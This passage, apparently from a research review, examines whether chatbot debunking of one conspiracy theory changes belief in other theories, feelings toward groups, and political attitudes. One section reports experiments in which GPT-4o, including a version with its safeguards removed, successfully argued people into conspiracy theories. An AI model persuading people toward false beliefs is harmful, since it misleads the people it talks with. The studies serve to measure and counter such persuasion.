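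Two months later, 529 people rated the theories again. In the persuaded group, belief in the other theories was still 2.46 points below its starting level. For theories that people had believed at the start, the difference between the groups was 5.3 points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 8.4). Similar shares of both groups dropped out (32% and 31%), so selective dropout probably doesn't explain the difference. The change in the focal belief did not shrink measurably, and the spillover lasted about as well.

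No other experiment in the paper checks this result. Costello and colleagues left the list of 15 conspiracy theories out of their second study, which had 1,553 believers, because they worried that rating the list at the start had prompted some people to name one. The focal belief fell again, by 12.3 points more than in the control group. Participants also became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promote the focal theory, but that follows from doubting the same theory and is little evidence about other beliefs.

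### Which of the other theories moved?

Many participants chose a focal theory that was also on the list of 15 statements. If someone discusses Kennedy's assassination with the chatbot and then gives a statement about it a lower rating, the drop is direct persuasion, not spillover. Costello and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 Turbo compare each focal theory with the statements and removed the matches, an average of 0.71 per participant. Among the 303 people whose theory closely resembled one of the statements, belief in that statement fell by 12 points more than in the control group. Leaving the matches in would have raised the average gap only from 4.7 to about 5, so a few matching errors can't explain the spillover.

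The matching removed statements of the same theory but kept statements of similar ones. The list includes theories that an alien craft crashed at Roswell and that alien bodies are stored at Area 51. Other theories claim that Kennedy, Martin Luther King and Princess Diana died because of plots, and that the US government allowed the attacks on Pearl Harbor and September 11 to happen. The list also includes the theory that Coca-Cola switched to a worse recipe to increase demand for the old one.

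If beliefs form a network, giving up the Roswell crash theory should weaken belief in the Area 51 theory more than belief in the Coca-Cola theory. Costello and colleagues did not test whether belief fell more for closely related theories. They report only the average change across the other theories. An average drop of 4.7 points could mean that belief in all 14 fell by 4.7 points, or that belief in the five most closely related to the debunked theory fell by about 13 points and belief in the other nine did not change.

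The ratings are in a public repository, so other researchers could still run the comparison. They would need a measure of how close two theories are. Costello and colleagues had already converted each focal theory into a *text embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, to sort the theories by topic. The same method could measure how close each of the 15 statements is to each focal theory. But with 774 people spread over more than a dozen topics, the differences would have to be fairly large for researchers to detect them.

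One can at least compare the average with static constraint. People who believed one theory on the list tended to believe the others. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of questions, was 0.90. For 15 questions, that implies an average correlation of about 0.375 between any two theories. If ratings of the different theories are about equally spread out, a person who rates one theory 16.8 points higher than someone else should rate any other theory about 6.3 points higher. Lowering belief in one theory by 16.8 points lowered belief in the others by an average of 4.7 points.

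The link between changes in the beliefs was about three quarters as strong as the link between the beliefs across people. This comparison is rough because people believed most of the focal theories strongly, and ratings of those theories varied less. In the hypothetical town, by contrast, opinions were correlated across people, but changing one did not change the others.

### When the chatbot argues for a conspiracy theory

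If talking someone out of one conspiracy theory weakens their belief in others, talking them into one might strengthen it. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 2,724 Americans that allow a comparison. Participants described a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept those who rated it between 25 and 75. GPT-4o then argued for the theory with half of them and against it with the other half.

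| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Focal belief after arguing against | Focal belief after arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | −12.1 | +13.7 |
| Standard | 814 | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | −11.2 | +4.8 |

Participants also filled in the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale before and after the conversation. Its 15 statements describe kinds of conspiracy, such as secret groups that control world events, without naming particular incidents. In the first experiment, scores rose after the chatbot promoted a theory and fell after it debunked one. Scores changed slightly in the same directions in the other two experiments, and somewhat less in the third, where the model had to use only accurate arguments.

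None of these experiments had a control group that talked about something else. Because a computer decided at random whether the chatbot would promote or debunk a conspiracy theory, the difference between the two groups shows that the direction of the argument affected general conspiracy beliefs. But it doesn't show how much of the difference came from each direction, and effects that look equal could easily be unequal. Suppose scores would have risen by 1.6 points anyway, as they did in the 2024 control group. A rise of 3 points after promotion would then include only 1.4 points of spillover, while a fall of 1 point after debunking would mean a spillover of 2.6 points.

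The scale also measures agreement with general statements, which is slightly different from belief in other theories. A woman who comes to believe that her government carried out the September 11 attacks has a direct reason to agree that governments kill their own citizens. Researchers can't remove one incident from a general statement that covers it, as they can remove Kennedy's assassination from a list of incidents. The scale is closer to T in the worked example, the belief that officials routinely cover things up, than to B, the untargeted theory about drug dealing. A network with a hub predicts a change in T, but a change in outlook would look the same.

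After the chatbot had promoted a theory, participants learned in a second conversation which of its claims were false. In the first experiment, this brought their belief in the focal theory to 5.8 points below where it had started. But participants did not fill in the general scale again after this correction. This leaves a practical worry that if the promotion also made them more suspicious of governments in general, the correction may not have reversed that.

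### Trust in the AI

Greater trust in the AI after the conversation can't by itself explain why people's beliefs about other theories change. In the first of the promotion experiments, trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after the chatbot promoted a theory and by 0.37 points after it debunked one, but general conspiracy beliefs moved in opposite directions in the two groups.

Trust also matters only modestly for the belief under discussion. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) combined three experiments with 2,594 participants and found that each extra point of trust in AI, measured before the conversation, went with an extra 2.1 points of persuasion. People whose trust was one standard deviation below average still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than the control group did. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin,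 Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 955 people that presented the same chatbot to some participants as an AI and to others as a human expert. The chatbot lowered confidence in the belief under discussion about equally either way.

A weaker version of the explanation survives. Somebody who has heard the AI reject one conspiracy theory can guess what it would say about the Moon landings, and if its arguments have impressed her, she may defer to that imagined opinion. A chatbot that promotes a theory would invite the opposite guess. This would produce spillover in both directions, and higher trust would increase it in both. No experiment has asked participants what they think the AI believes about the other theories. (The same guess could also lead people to give the answers they think the researchers want.)

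### Careful reasoning that carries over

Costello and colleagues favor reasoning as the explanation for their 2024 results. They argue that people generally revise their beliefs when they see good evidence, and that believers in conspiracy theories had rarely seen evidence that addressed their own reasons. They take both the spillover and its persistence as signs that participants had thought seriously about the arguments. In the 1980s, the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo called this kind of persuasion the *central route* and argued that the resulting change tends to last. They distinguished it from the *peripheral route*, in which people respond to surface cues such as the speaker's likeability and the change tends to fade.

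The central route explains well why the focal belief stayed weaker for two months, but it doesn't explain spillover by itself. Someone can think carefully about bullet trajectories in Dallas and conclude that Oswald acted alone without learning anything about Princess Diana's death. Careful reasoning will affect their other beliefs only if they develop a habit of thinking that they apply to those beliefs, or hear arguments that also bear on them.

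The evidence for a new habit is weak. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to classify the 2024 conversations, and it rated the chatbot as making at least moderate use of encouragement to think critically in 99% of them, but nobody checked these ratings systematically. About 12 days after the conversation, participants completed a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to revise one's beliefs in light of evidence. *Just the Facts* reports that people one standard deviation higher on this trait had lowered their focal belief by about 3.7 points more. However, the Bayes factor was only 1.09, which means the data are almost equally likely whether or not the trait makes a difference.

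More importantly, the persuaded group did not score higher than the control group on that questionnaire (d = 0.04, confidence interval −0.12 to 0.20), although the spillover to other theories had been d = 0.21. If the conversation had taught people to think more carefully, their descriptions of their own thinking would probably show at least some of the change. People may use a new habit without reporting it, so a better test is whether they judge theories about later events more sceptically.

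Arguments that apply to more than one theory are a more likely way for change to spread to other beliefs. *Just the Facts* best describes what these chatbots argue, although it tracks only the belief under discussion. In its first experiment, with 1,290 believers, Costello, Pennycook and Rand changed one feature of the conversation at a time. They told participants in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, framed the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the AI's answers, or instructed it to inform rather than persuade. None of these changes detectably weakened the effect, but forbidding the AI to use evidence and reasoning did. Belief then fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard conversation.

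Language models then extracted and classified about 30,000 claims from the conversations in this experiment. Nearly half (47%) were specific facts, such as that the flag on the Moon had a rod along its top edge. These resemble the worked example's argument that a video is fake, which lowers the focal belief without changing belief in other theories. About 4% were inferences, such as that a faked Moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for half a century. Another 3% were about what counts as evidence, such as that a motive doesn't prove a crime. Claims of these last two kinds can apply to many conspiracy theories, as can some of the vaguer claims, such as that governments sometimes produce misleading paperwork for ordinary reasons.

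This mix would explain a ratio well below 1, because most of what the chatbot says is about one theory and only a small part is about all of them. The ratio may also depend on the model, since the mix does. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, which used GPT-5.2, inferences made up 16% of the claims, four times the earlier share, while specific facts fell to 37%. If general arguments cause the spillover, GPT-5.2 should produce more of it than GPT-4 Turbo did in the 2024 study. The experiment had 903 participants and a control group, but it couldn't test this prediction because participants rated only their focal theory.

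The chatbot's encouragement to think critically is hard to separate from its evidence. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand grouped the persuasion strategies that tend to occur together, encouraging critical thinking was in the same group as rebutting claims and pointing out fallacies. The focal belief fell more in conversations that used more of these strategies. One can't tell from these data which of the strategies lowered the focal belief, or whether the same ones would change other beliefs.

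### A weaker general outlook

Costello and colleagues also describe the 2024 result as a reduction in a broader conspiratorial worldview, which is a different explanation from careful reasoning. People who have become less inclined to see plots should doubt real conspiracies as well as false ones, while people who reason better should doubt only the false ones.

The 2024 study included a small test of whether people became better at telling true conspiracies from false ones. Alongside the 15 false theories, participants rated three conspiracies that really happened: MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments; Operation Northwoods, a Pentagon proposal to stage attacks and blame Cuba; and the tobacco industry's concealment of the harm of smoking. The researchers subtracted each person's belief in the false theories from their belief in the true ones. Afterwards, this measure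 of discernment was 1.46 points higher in the persuaded group than in the control group. The difference was in the direction Costello and colleagues said they expected, but it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

The conversations lowered belief in the false conspiracy theories by about 4.7 points but improved discernment by only 1.46. This implies that they also lowered belief in true, documented conspiracies by about 3.2 points, roughly two thirds as much. The estimate is approximate because the two figures come from different statistical models, but it suggests that people became less suspicious in general, which weakens the case that they reasoned more carefully.

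The researchers suggest that people may have failed to distinguish the true conspiracies because they rated them in a block of mostly false ones. That is plausible, but it also weakens the main result. If participants lowered their ratings of the true conspiracies only because they were lowering every rating in the block, they may have lowered some ratings of false theories for the same reason. Belief did not fall among people whose focal theory was true, but only about 1% of participants in the second study named such a theory. That result also mainly reflects what GPT-4 Turbo could argue and has little to do with spillover.

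A change in general outlook probably isn't the whole explanation. If the focal theory depends on that outlook about as much as the average theory on the list does, a change that lowers belief in the other theories by 4.7 points would lower belief in the focal theory by 4.7 points too. The remaining 12 points would have to come from something specific to the focal theory. For the outlook to account for the entire drop, the focal theory would have to depend on it three and a half times as strongly as the others do. That seems unlikely, because participants' focal theories were so often the same ones that appear on the list.

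Some evidence suggests that the outlook also affects how easily people change their minds. In all three promotion experiments, debunking worked less well, relative to promotion, on people who began with stronger general conspiracy beliefs. In the 2024 study, this tendency was not statistically significant, and the most conspiratorial tenth of participants still lowered their focal belief by 9 points more than the control group. A network of beliefs would produce the same result if these people's beliefs support each other more strongly.

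The averages fit a network just as well. By Wyer's formula, a ratio of 0.28 means that a typical participant would think another theory 28 percentage points more likely if she were sure her focal theory was true than if she were sure it was false. A network centred on T would also explain why belief in MK Ultra fell, since someone who decides that officials cover up less than she had supposed has a reason to doubt any alleged cover-up, including real ones.

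Measuring T directly would help separate this from the effect of arguments about particular theories. In their second study, Costello and colleagues asked people how much they trust institutions, which is close to the opposite of T. They asked after the conversation and used the answers to predict who would be persuaded. People were randomly assigned to talk with the persuasive chatbot or not, so comparing the two groups' answers would show whether eight minutes of argument about one conspiracy theory made people trust institutions more.

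## Follow-up surveys about events that happened later

When a survey asks about an event that happened after the conversation, the chatbot can't have argued about that event, and participants can't repeat an earlier answer about it. They are also unlikely to still be trying to please the researchers a month or two later, in a new survey about something else. Any remaining difference between the groups in how much they believe a theory about the new event must come from something participants carried over from the conversation. This could be a habit of checking evidence, a weaker tendency to see plots, or a changed belief about the old event that bears on the new one.

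Costello, Rabb and colleagues describe two such follow-ups in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. Each began with an experiment in the days after an attack on a public figure. The attacks were too recent to be in the chatbot's training data, so the researchers added the known facts to its instructions, along with a list of debunked rumours and open questions.

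### The second attempt on Donald Trump

The experiment on the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump began three days after the shooting. Of its 789 participants, 472 held a view that GPT-4o classified as conspiratorial or possibly so. For example, some Democrats thought the attempt was faked, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. Half of the participants talked with Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, which argued against their theory. A quarter read a list of 15 facts about the shooting, and the rest debated with the same model whether cats or dogs make better companions. Participants' belief in their theory fell by about 7 points more in the group that heard arguments against it from Gemini than in the cats-and-dogs group (d = 0.38).

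Two months later a gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors charged him with attempted assassination. Four days after this second attempt, the researchers opened a survey about it, and 270 of the believers took part. In one question, the researchers asked who would end up knowing the truth about the attempt. People in the persuaded group were less likely than the others to say only a few powerful people would (odds ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.84). They were also less likely to think the truth would be hidden from most people (0.48, interval 0.29 to 0.78).

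The odds of an answer are the probability that someone gives it divided by the probability that they don't. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other. If half of the control group thinks the truth will be hidden, the odds in that group are 1, so an odds ratio of 0.48 means odds of 0.48 in the persuaded group, or a probability of 0.48 / 1.48 = 32%. If 80% of the control group thinks so, the same odds ratio means a probability of 66% in the persuaded group. Halving the odds roughly halves the probability only when the answer is rare, for example from 10% to 5%.

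The abstract of an earlier version of the paper described persuaded participants as "half as likely" to believe conspiracy theories about the second attempt. That overstates the result unless few people in the control group believed them, which is doubtful because the participants had all suspected a conspiracy behind the first attempt. The current version calls the evidence suggestive.

Even so, the effect is surprisingly large. Multiplying the natural logarithm of an odds ratio by 0.55 gives a rough equivalent in d, which is 0.36 and 0.40 for these two answers. If these estimates are right, the conversation changed beliefs about a new event two months later about as much as it had changed the focal belief within minutes. The spillover ratio would be about 1, compared with 0.18 in d for the other theories in the 2024 study. The confidence intervals run from about 0.1 to nearly 0.7, so the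 true effect could be much smaller. The two answers also come from the same people and mean nearly the same thing, so they are closer to one finding than two.

### Who comes back

Follow-up surveys can also mislead when different kinds of people return from each group. Suppose the chatbot irritates the most suspicious tenth of its group so much that they ignore the next invitation, while equally suspicious people in the control group come back. Average suspicion will then be lower in the chatbot group at the follow-up, even if nobody's beliefs have changed.

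In the Trump experiment, almost the same share of believers returned from the persuaded group (58.7%) as from the two control groups combined (58.1%), but those who returned may still have differed from those who didn't. The chatbot had lowered the focal belief by 9.1 points among those who returned and by 4.6 points among those who didn't. That gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.135), but if it is real, it would make the later effect look larger than it was.

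The usual correction is to weight the people who return. The researchers estimated each person's probability of returning from their age, education, party, belief in God, trust in AI, and belief ratings before and after the conversation. They weighted each person who returned by 1 divided by that probability, so someone with a 50% chance of returning counts as two people and someone with an 80% chance counts as 1.25. The weighted sample then resembles the original one on these characteristics.

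Weighting hardly changed the odds ratios, which became 0.55 and 0.49. But weighting can't correct for characteristics that nobody measured, or make up for a type of person who is missing from the follow-up entirely. Twenty-seven believers had quit the Trump experiment before the second set of ratings. Of these, 24 were in the persuaded group, which lost about a tenth of its members. None of the 27 took the follow-up survey.

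### From Charlie Kirk to a church shooting

The second experiment was larger than the Trump experiment, and this time the researchers registered their main analyses in advance. It began six days after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, and 1,042 of its participants held a conspiratorial view of the killing. The groups were set up as before, but the chatbot used a newer model, Gemini Pro 2.5. The focal belief fell by 7.5 points more in the persuaded group than in the cats-and-dogs group (d = 0.37). The chatbot wrongly told a few participants that Kirk was still alive. The researchers kept those conversations in the analysis, but leaving them out barely changes the result.

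Eighteen days after Kirk's death, an attacker shot worshippers and set fire to a Latter-day Saint church in Michigan. The researchers began a new survey 11 days later, and 872 of the believers took part. They answered three questions about the attack: whether there was a cover-up, whether hidden factors were behind it, and how much they trusted the official explanation. They also rated five general statements adapted from the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale.

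| Belief at follow-up | Effect of the conversation | After weighting for return |
|---|---|---|
| Second Trump attempt: only a powerful few will know the truth | odds ratio 0.52 (p = 0.009) | 0.55 (p = 0.023) |
| Second Trump attempt: the truth will be hidden from most people | odds ratio 0.48 (p = 0.004) | 0.49 (p = 0.007) |
| Conspiracy behind the church shooting | −0.46 points (p = 0.75) | −0.03 points (p = 0.98) |
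| General conspiracy beliefs | −3.33 points (p = 0.044) | −2.34 points (p = 0.16) |

The conversation about Kirk had no detectable effect on beliefs about the church shooting. The confidence interval, from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 2.4, rules out a spillover ratio much above 0.45 but not the 2024 ratio of 0.28, which would have produced a fall of about 2 points here.

General conspiracy beliefs were lower in the persuaded group, but the difference was barely statistically significant. Selective return is a bigger worry here, because 85.7% of the persuaded group came back, compared with 81.6% of the control groups. After weighting, the difference in beliefs shrank by a point and was no longer significant.

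The researchers also calculated how far selective return could distort the result. They removed the extra returners from the persuaded group, first assuming they were its most conspiratorial members and then assuming they were its least. The estimated effect was a fall of between 1.1 and 5.7 points, but allowing for sampling error, it could have been anything from a fall of 9.7 points to a rise of 3.0.

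The study could not reliably detect an effect this small, so losing significance after weighting doesn't show that there was no effect. Costello, Rabb and colleagues calculate that it had an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 4.6 points in general beliefs, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall of 2.5. They note that their estimates are similar to the 2.46-point fall at two months in the 2024 study, although that fall was measured from the persuaded group's own starting level, not against a control group.

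The general statements also lack this design's main advantage, because the chatbot could have addressed them in the original conversation. A general statement may cover the focal theory too, as in the promotion experiments.

### The persistence analysis

The researchers expected that comparing the groups might not detect a small effect, so they also registered a second method. It comes from Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, who used it to measure how much of a change in people's preference between Kamala Harris and Trump was left more than a month after a conversation. It needs three ratings from each person: one before the conversation, one just after it and one at the follow-up. A regression then finds the numbers that best fit this equation:

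(follow-up − before) = b₀ + b₁ × (after − before) + b₂ × before + error

b₁ measures how much of the immediate change remains at the follow-up. It is 1 if the whole change lasts, so that someone who fell by 10 points is still 10 points lower, and 0 if none of it lasts and the immediate change does not predict the later one. Lin and colleagues found a b₁ of 0.34 for candidate preference, which means that about a third of the change remained.

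The method is useful because it accounts for how much each person changed. People the chatbot failed to persuade have no change that could last, so they only add noise to a comparison of groups. Lin and colleagues simulated experiments with 400 combinations of settings. Comparing the groups at follow-up gave a significant result in 41% of them, while the persistence analysis did so in 85%. In their actual data, comparing the groups suggested that 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, but this was not statistically significant.

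In the Kirk study, the first two ratings are about Kirk's death and the third is about something else. The equation can still be used, but b₁ no longer measures how much of a change remains, because nobody had a belief about the church shooting to change. Moving the "before" rating to the right-hand side makes its meaning clearer:

follow-up = b₀ + b₁ × after + (1 − b₁ + b₂) × before + error

So b₁ compares people who started with the same belief about Kirk's death but ended the conversation with different ones. It was 0.12 for the church shooting (p = 0.019) and 0.19 for general conspiracy beliefs (p < 0.001). If two people started at 70 and one dropped to 60 while the other stayed at 70, the first person's belief in a conspiracy behind the church shooting would be about 1.2 points lower than the other's. The researchers describe this as 12% of the initial change still being observable.

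These figures do not show that the change in belief about Kirk caused the later difference. A computer chose who talked with the persuasive chatbot, but not whose beliefs would change. People who take evidence seriously may be easier to persuade about Kirk and also, with or without the conversation, slower to suspect a plot behind a church shooting. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method is correlational. They argue that a confounding factor is unlikely because it would have to affect the second and third ratings but not the first, which was only about eight minutes before the second. But a willingness to follow evidence could do that, because it affects the rating only once someone presents the evidence.

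Noise in the ratings can have the same effect. Suppose a woman who would usually answer 70 and a man who would usually answer 50 both happen to answer 60 before the conversation. A few minutes later, each gives their usual answer, so she appears to have risen by 10 points and he appears to have fallen by 10. A month later, she is more suspicious of the church shooting than he is because she is a more suspicious person. In the persistence analysis, this would look like a change that carried over, although neither of them changed their mind.

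*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows how serious this problem can be, using the example of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In its simulations, controlling for people's rough ratings of the heat instead of the recorded temperature left a statistically significant link between ice cream sales and deaths 92% of the time. Larger samples make this error more likely because they make it easier to detect the part of the link that the noisy ratings fail to remove. The simulations by Lin and colleagues could not show this problem because they assumed the first rating had no noise.

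A rough calculation suggests that noise could account for figures like those in the Kirk study. Suppose a fifth of the variation in people's ratings is noise, independent from one rating to the next, and each point of lasting suspicion adds half a point to the rating of the church shooting. The analysis would then give a b₁ of 0.22 in a group that nobody had tried to persuade, and 0.14 in a group where persuasion varied as much as the noise but had no effect on later beliefs. The actual b₁ for the church shooting was 0.26 in the control groups and 0.10 in the persuaded group. The difference may be chance (p = 0.14), but it is in the direction that noise would produce.

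Costello, Rabb and colleagues also multiply the chatbot's immediate effect on beliefs about Kirk by the link between those beliefs and the later ones. For the church shooting, this gives a statistically significant indirect effect of 6.36 × 0.123, or about 0.8 points. Random assignment supports only the first number, so the product has the same weakness as b₁. The total effect, which random assignment does support, was close to zero.

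### Why the two follow-ups might differ

The most interesting explanation is that the two attempts on Trump's life were so alike. They had the same target and happened in the same election campaign. Someone who thinks Trump's own team staged the July shooting has an obvious reason to think it staged the second attempt too, and loses that reason if they give up the first theory. Kirk's death has no such connection to an attack on a Michigan church. A belief network would produce this pattern, while a change in general outlook should have lowered suspicion of the church shooting as well, unless theories about it depend very little on that outlook. But each group of participants rated only one later event, so any other difference between the studies could also explain the results.

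The chatbot's arguments were one such difference. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump in July, so the chatbot relied less on facts and reasoning than it does against older theories. Instead, it more often urged caution until more was known, asked open questions and recommended credible sources. These approaches apply equally well to the next attack. More was known about Kirk's killer, and the chatbot argued against theories about that attack much as it does against older ones. If general arguments cause spillover, the Trump conversations should have produced more of it than the Kirk conversations, however similar the later event was.

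The researchers suggest that there may have been no effect for the church shooting because fewer people saw a conspiracy in it. Average suspicion was 48 points, compared with about 63 for Kirk's death and 65 for the first attempt on Trump's life. Lower suspicion leaves a little less belief to remove, but this is probably not the main reason, because the 15 theories in the 2024 study had an even lower average, 39, and belief in them still fell.

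Chance could also explain much of the difference. A true effect of about d = 0.15 lies just inside the confidence intervals for both Trump answers and for the church shooting, and it is close to the estimate for general conspiracy beliefs (d = 0.14). Results this far apart would be somewhat unlikely if the true effect were the same. But the Trump follow-up was small and its analysis was not preregistered, so its estimates are more likely to be too high than the church shooting estimate is.

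## Chatbot experiments on political and group attitudes

Political attitudes often depend on factual beliefs. Someone may oppose a higher minimum wage because she thinks it would put people out of work. If a chatbot persuades her that few jobs would be lost, her opposition should soften, and some of her other opinions may change too. The conspiracy experiments mostly measured parallel claims, but political experiments can also measure dependent attitudes like hers, where spillover should be easier to find.

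### Central and distant beliefs

Studies of fact-checking find that corrections reliably change people's factual beliefs but have a negligible effect on the attitudes those beliefs seem to support. Perhaps people take their attitudes from their party and find reasons for them afterwards, so the beliefs don't really support the attitudes. Or perhaps fact-checkers correct beliefs that few people's attitudes depend on.

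*When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) tests the second explanation in experiments on two large online samples. A language model asked participants about an attitude they held deeply and identified the belief they described as central to it. Participants then received, at random, a factual argument against that belief, a factual argument against a more distant belief (relevant to the attitude, but one they hadn't mentioned), or a placebo. The arguments weakened both kinds of belief, and the effects were still there a week later. But the attitude changed more, and for longer, when the argument was against the central belief.

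A belief network with links of unequal strength would produce this result. Suppose the link between the woman's belief about job losses and her attitude to the minimum wage has a strength of 0.5, so that the attitude changes half as much as the belief. Her belief that most people who earn the minimum wage are teenagers has a link of only 0.1. An argument that lowers her belief about job losses by 20 points will raise her support for a higher minimum wage by 10 points, while an equally effective argument about teenagers will raise it by 2. If she has one belief with a link of 0.5 and nine with links of 0.1, correcting one of the ten at random will give a spillover ratio of 0.14 on average. A researcher who sees only this average might conclude that facts hardly affect her attitude, even though her belief about job losses affects it strongly.

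A general political outlook explains the result less easily. If her attitude and both beliefs all came from being conservative, an argument against either belief would change the attitude only by making her less conservative. To explain the result, we would then have to assume that arguments against central beliefs change people's general politics more than arguments against other beliefs do.

The attitude may have changed more after the argument against the central belief because that argument lowered belief more, even if both beliefs were linked to the attitude equally strongly. The conversation with the language model may also have strengthened the link between the central belief and the attitude. Participants had just named that belief as their reason for the attitude, and in the 1984 experiment on trucks and highway paving, using one statement to judge another seemed to create a link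 between them. Nobody had asked participants to connect the distant belief to anything. A study could test whether the difference remains when people name their reasons weeks before they read the argument.

Arguments against a belief could also make people more confident in it. Velez and Liu's *Confronting Core Issues* used tailored experiments to study whether this happens with people's convictions. Studies of contentious issues rarely find such a backfire, and the central beliefs in the 2025 experiments weakened even though they supported deeply held attitudes.

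### Antisemitic theories and feelings toward Jews

Rabb and colleagues tested whether a change in belief also changes feelings about a group of people. Their 1,224 American participants each believed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against the theory with some participants and discussed working from home with others. The rest also discussed working from home, then read a message stating that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The message contained no evidence against the theory, so these participants' responses show how much people change their answers just because they know what the researchers disapprove of.

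| Outcome | Debunking compared with irrelevant conversation | Debunking compared with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the focal theory | −13.1 points (d = 0.64) | −9.3 points (d = 0.46) |
| Favourability toward Jews, all participants | +0.95 (d = 0.04, not significant) | +0.46 (d = 0.03, not significant) |
| Favourability toward Jews, 266 participants who began below 50 | +7.3 (d = 0.45) | +6.1 (d = 0.37) |

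Across all participants, the spillover ratio in d was only about 0.06. Among the 266 who began with an unfavourable view, it was about 0.7, which is probably too high because selecting people by their ratings inflates d. Using the spread of ratings among all participants would give a d of about 0.3 and a ratio of about 0.5, still well above the ratios for parallel conspiracy theories.

If favourability rose by 7.3 points in this group but by less than a point on average, it must have stayed level or fallen slightly among everyone else. Nearly four in five of these believers in antisemitic theories had rated Jews at 50 or higher. For many of them, the theory was apparently not a reason to dislike Jews, so giving it up was no reason to rate Jews higher. Those who already gave very high ratings also had little room to raise them.

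People who began with less favourable views of Jews lowered their belief in the theory somewhat less than others did, but their feelings towards Jews changed most. This is hard to explain with a single network that has the same links for everyone. It makes more sense if the link between the theory and the feeling is strong in some people and nearly absent in others.

Rabb and colleagues conclude that conspiracy beliefs help cause prejudice. They also cite a British experiment in which exposing 57 people to a theory about Jews and the September 11 attacks increased prejudice. But a chatbot can hardly argue against a theory about Jewish control of the media without talking about Jews, and what it says may directly improve people's feelings toward them. The warning group rules out most of the effect of wanting to please the researchers, but it can't show whether feelings improved this way or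 because people believed the theory less.

Participants also rated ten other groups, including Muslims, atheists and Hispanics, before and after the conversation. Rabb and colleagues report results only for Jews, but the other ratings could show how general the change was. If people also became warmer toward Muslims, the conversation may have weakened a broader prejudice. If they became warmer only toward Jews, a specific link between the theory and feelings toward Jews would be more likely.

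Rabb and colleagues don't report how belief in the other conspiracy theories changed. At the start, participants rated 15 statements, including the six antisemitic theories, theories about Area 51 and the Moon landings, and several conspiracies that really happened. They rated only the focal theory immediately after the conversation, then the full list again about five weeks later.

In the initial ratings, people who believed more of the antisemitic theories viewed Jews less favourably (an association of −0.24). The association was only about a third as strong for the other false theories, so dislike of Jews was more closely linked to antisemitic theories than to a general tendency to believe in conspiracies.

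For the follow-up, 896 participants returned. The persistence analysis suggests that 49% of the change in the focal belief remained, along with 53% of the change in favourability among people who had begun with an unfavourable view. As in the Kirk study, these figures are correlational. When Rabb and colleagues compared the randomly assigned groups, the effect on the focal belief was still significant, but the effect on favourability was not. The study was too small to show whether the effect on favourability had lasted. If 53% of the original 7.3-point effect remained, it would be 3.9 points, which is no larger than the margin of error on the original estimate, and about a quarter of the participants had since dropped out.

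### Moderate opinions and colder feelings

A person who moves closer to the other side on an issue might also come to like the people on that side more. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested this with 811 Americans on US support for Ukraine. Participants chose a position from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). GPT-4o then spent up to six minutes trying to persuade half of them to choose 4, which meant keeping support at its current level.

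By Walter's measure, polarisation fell by about 20 percentage points compared with the control group. It was still lower a month later, in a survey that Walter ran with a different name and design so that participants wouldn't connect it with the experiment. The control chatbot also discussed Ukraine, but its instructions were to validate people's opinions and make them more confident. Some of the 20-point difference may therefore come from the control group becoming more polarised.

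Most measures of feeling toward opponents did not change. People reported understanding better how someone could hold an entirely different opinion, but this may not be spillover. To move a supporter of Ukraine toward the centre, the chatbot had to present the other side's arguments, and hearing those arguments is a direct way to understand the people who make them.

The question wording may also have hidden some spillover. Walter asked how participants felt about someone with a *very different* opinion from their own. A participant who moves from 7 to 5 still has to imagine someone far from his own view, perhaps at 1. He might now feel warmer toward people at 4, but the question wouldn't measure that. A better test would be to ask everyone about the same opponent, such as a person who wants to stop all support.

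Walter's second experiment, with 838 participants, was about immigration. It compared GPT-4o with human persuaders, who earned a $1 bonus if they succeeded, and with a written list of the same arguments. Polarisation fell by about 10 percentage points in all three groups. Only the AI conversation made participants see their opponents' moral values as more similar to their own. None of the methods significantly affected how much of a dollar participants gave to someone who had started on the opposite side.

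This experiment had no control group that received no persuasion. Walter excluded people who began at the midpoint, so regression to the mean would move the remaining answers somewhat closer to the midpoint even if nobody had changed their mind. And if all three methods made people more generous by the same amount, comparing the methods would not reveal it.

Other experiments also find that opinions change more easily than feelings about opponents. Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of persuasive AI. All four changed people's attitudes on the issue and increased support for candidates who shared the position the AI had argued for. The effects on democratic reciprocity, roughly the respect and fair treatment that people grant their political opponents, were weaker and inconsistent. People have an obvious reason to vote for a candidate they agree with, but changing their minds about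 a policy gives them much less reason to respect those who still disagree with them on that policy or on other issues.

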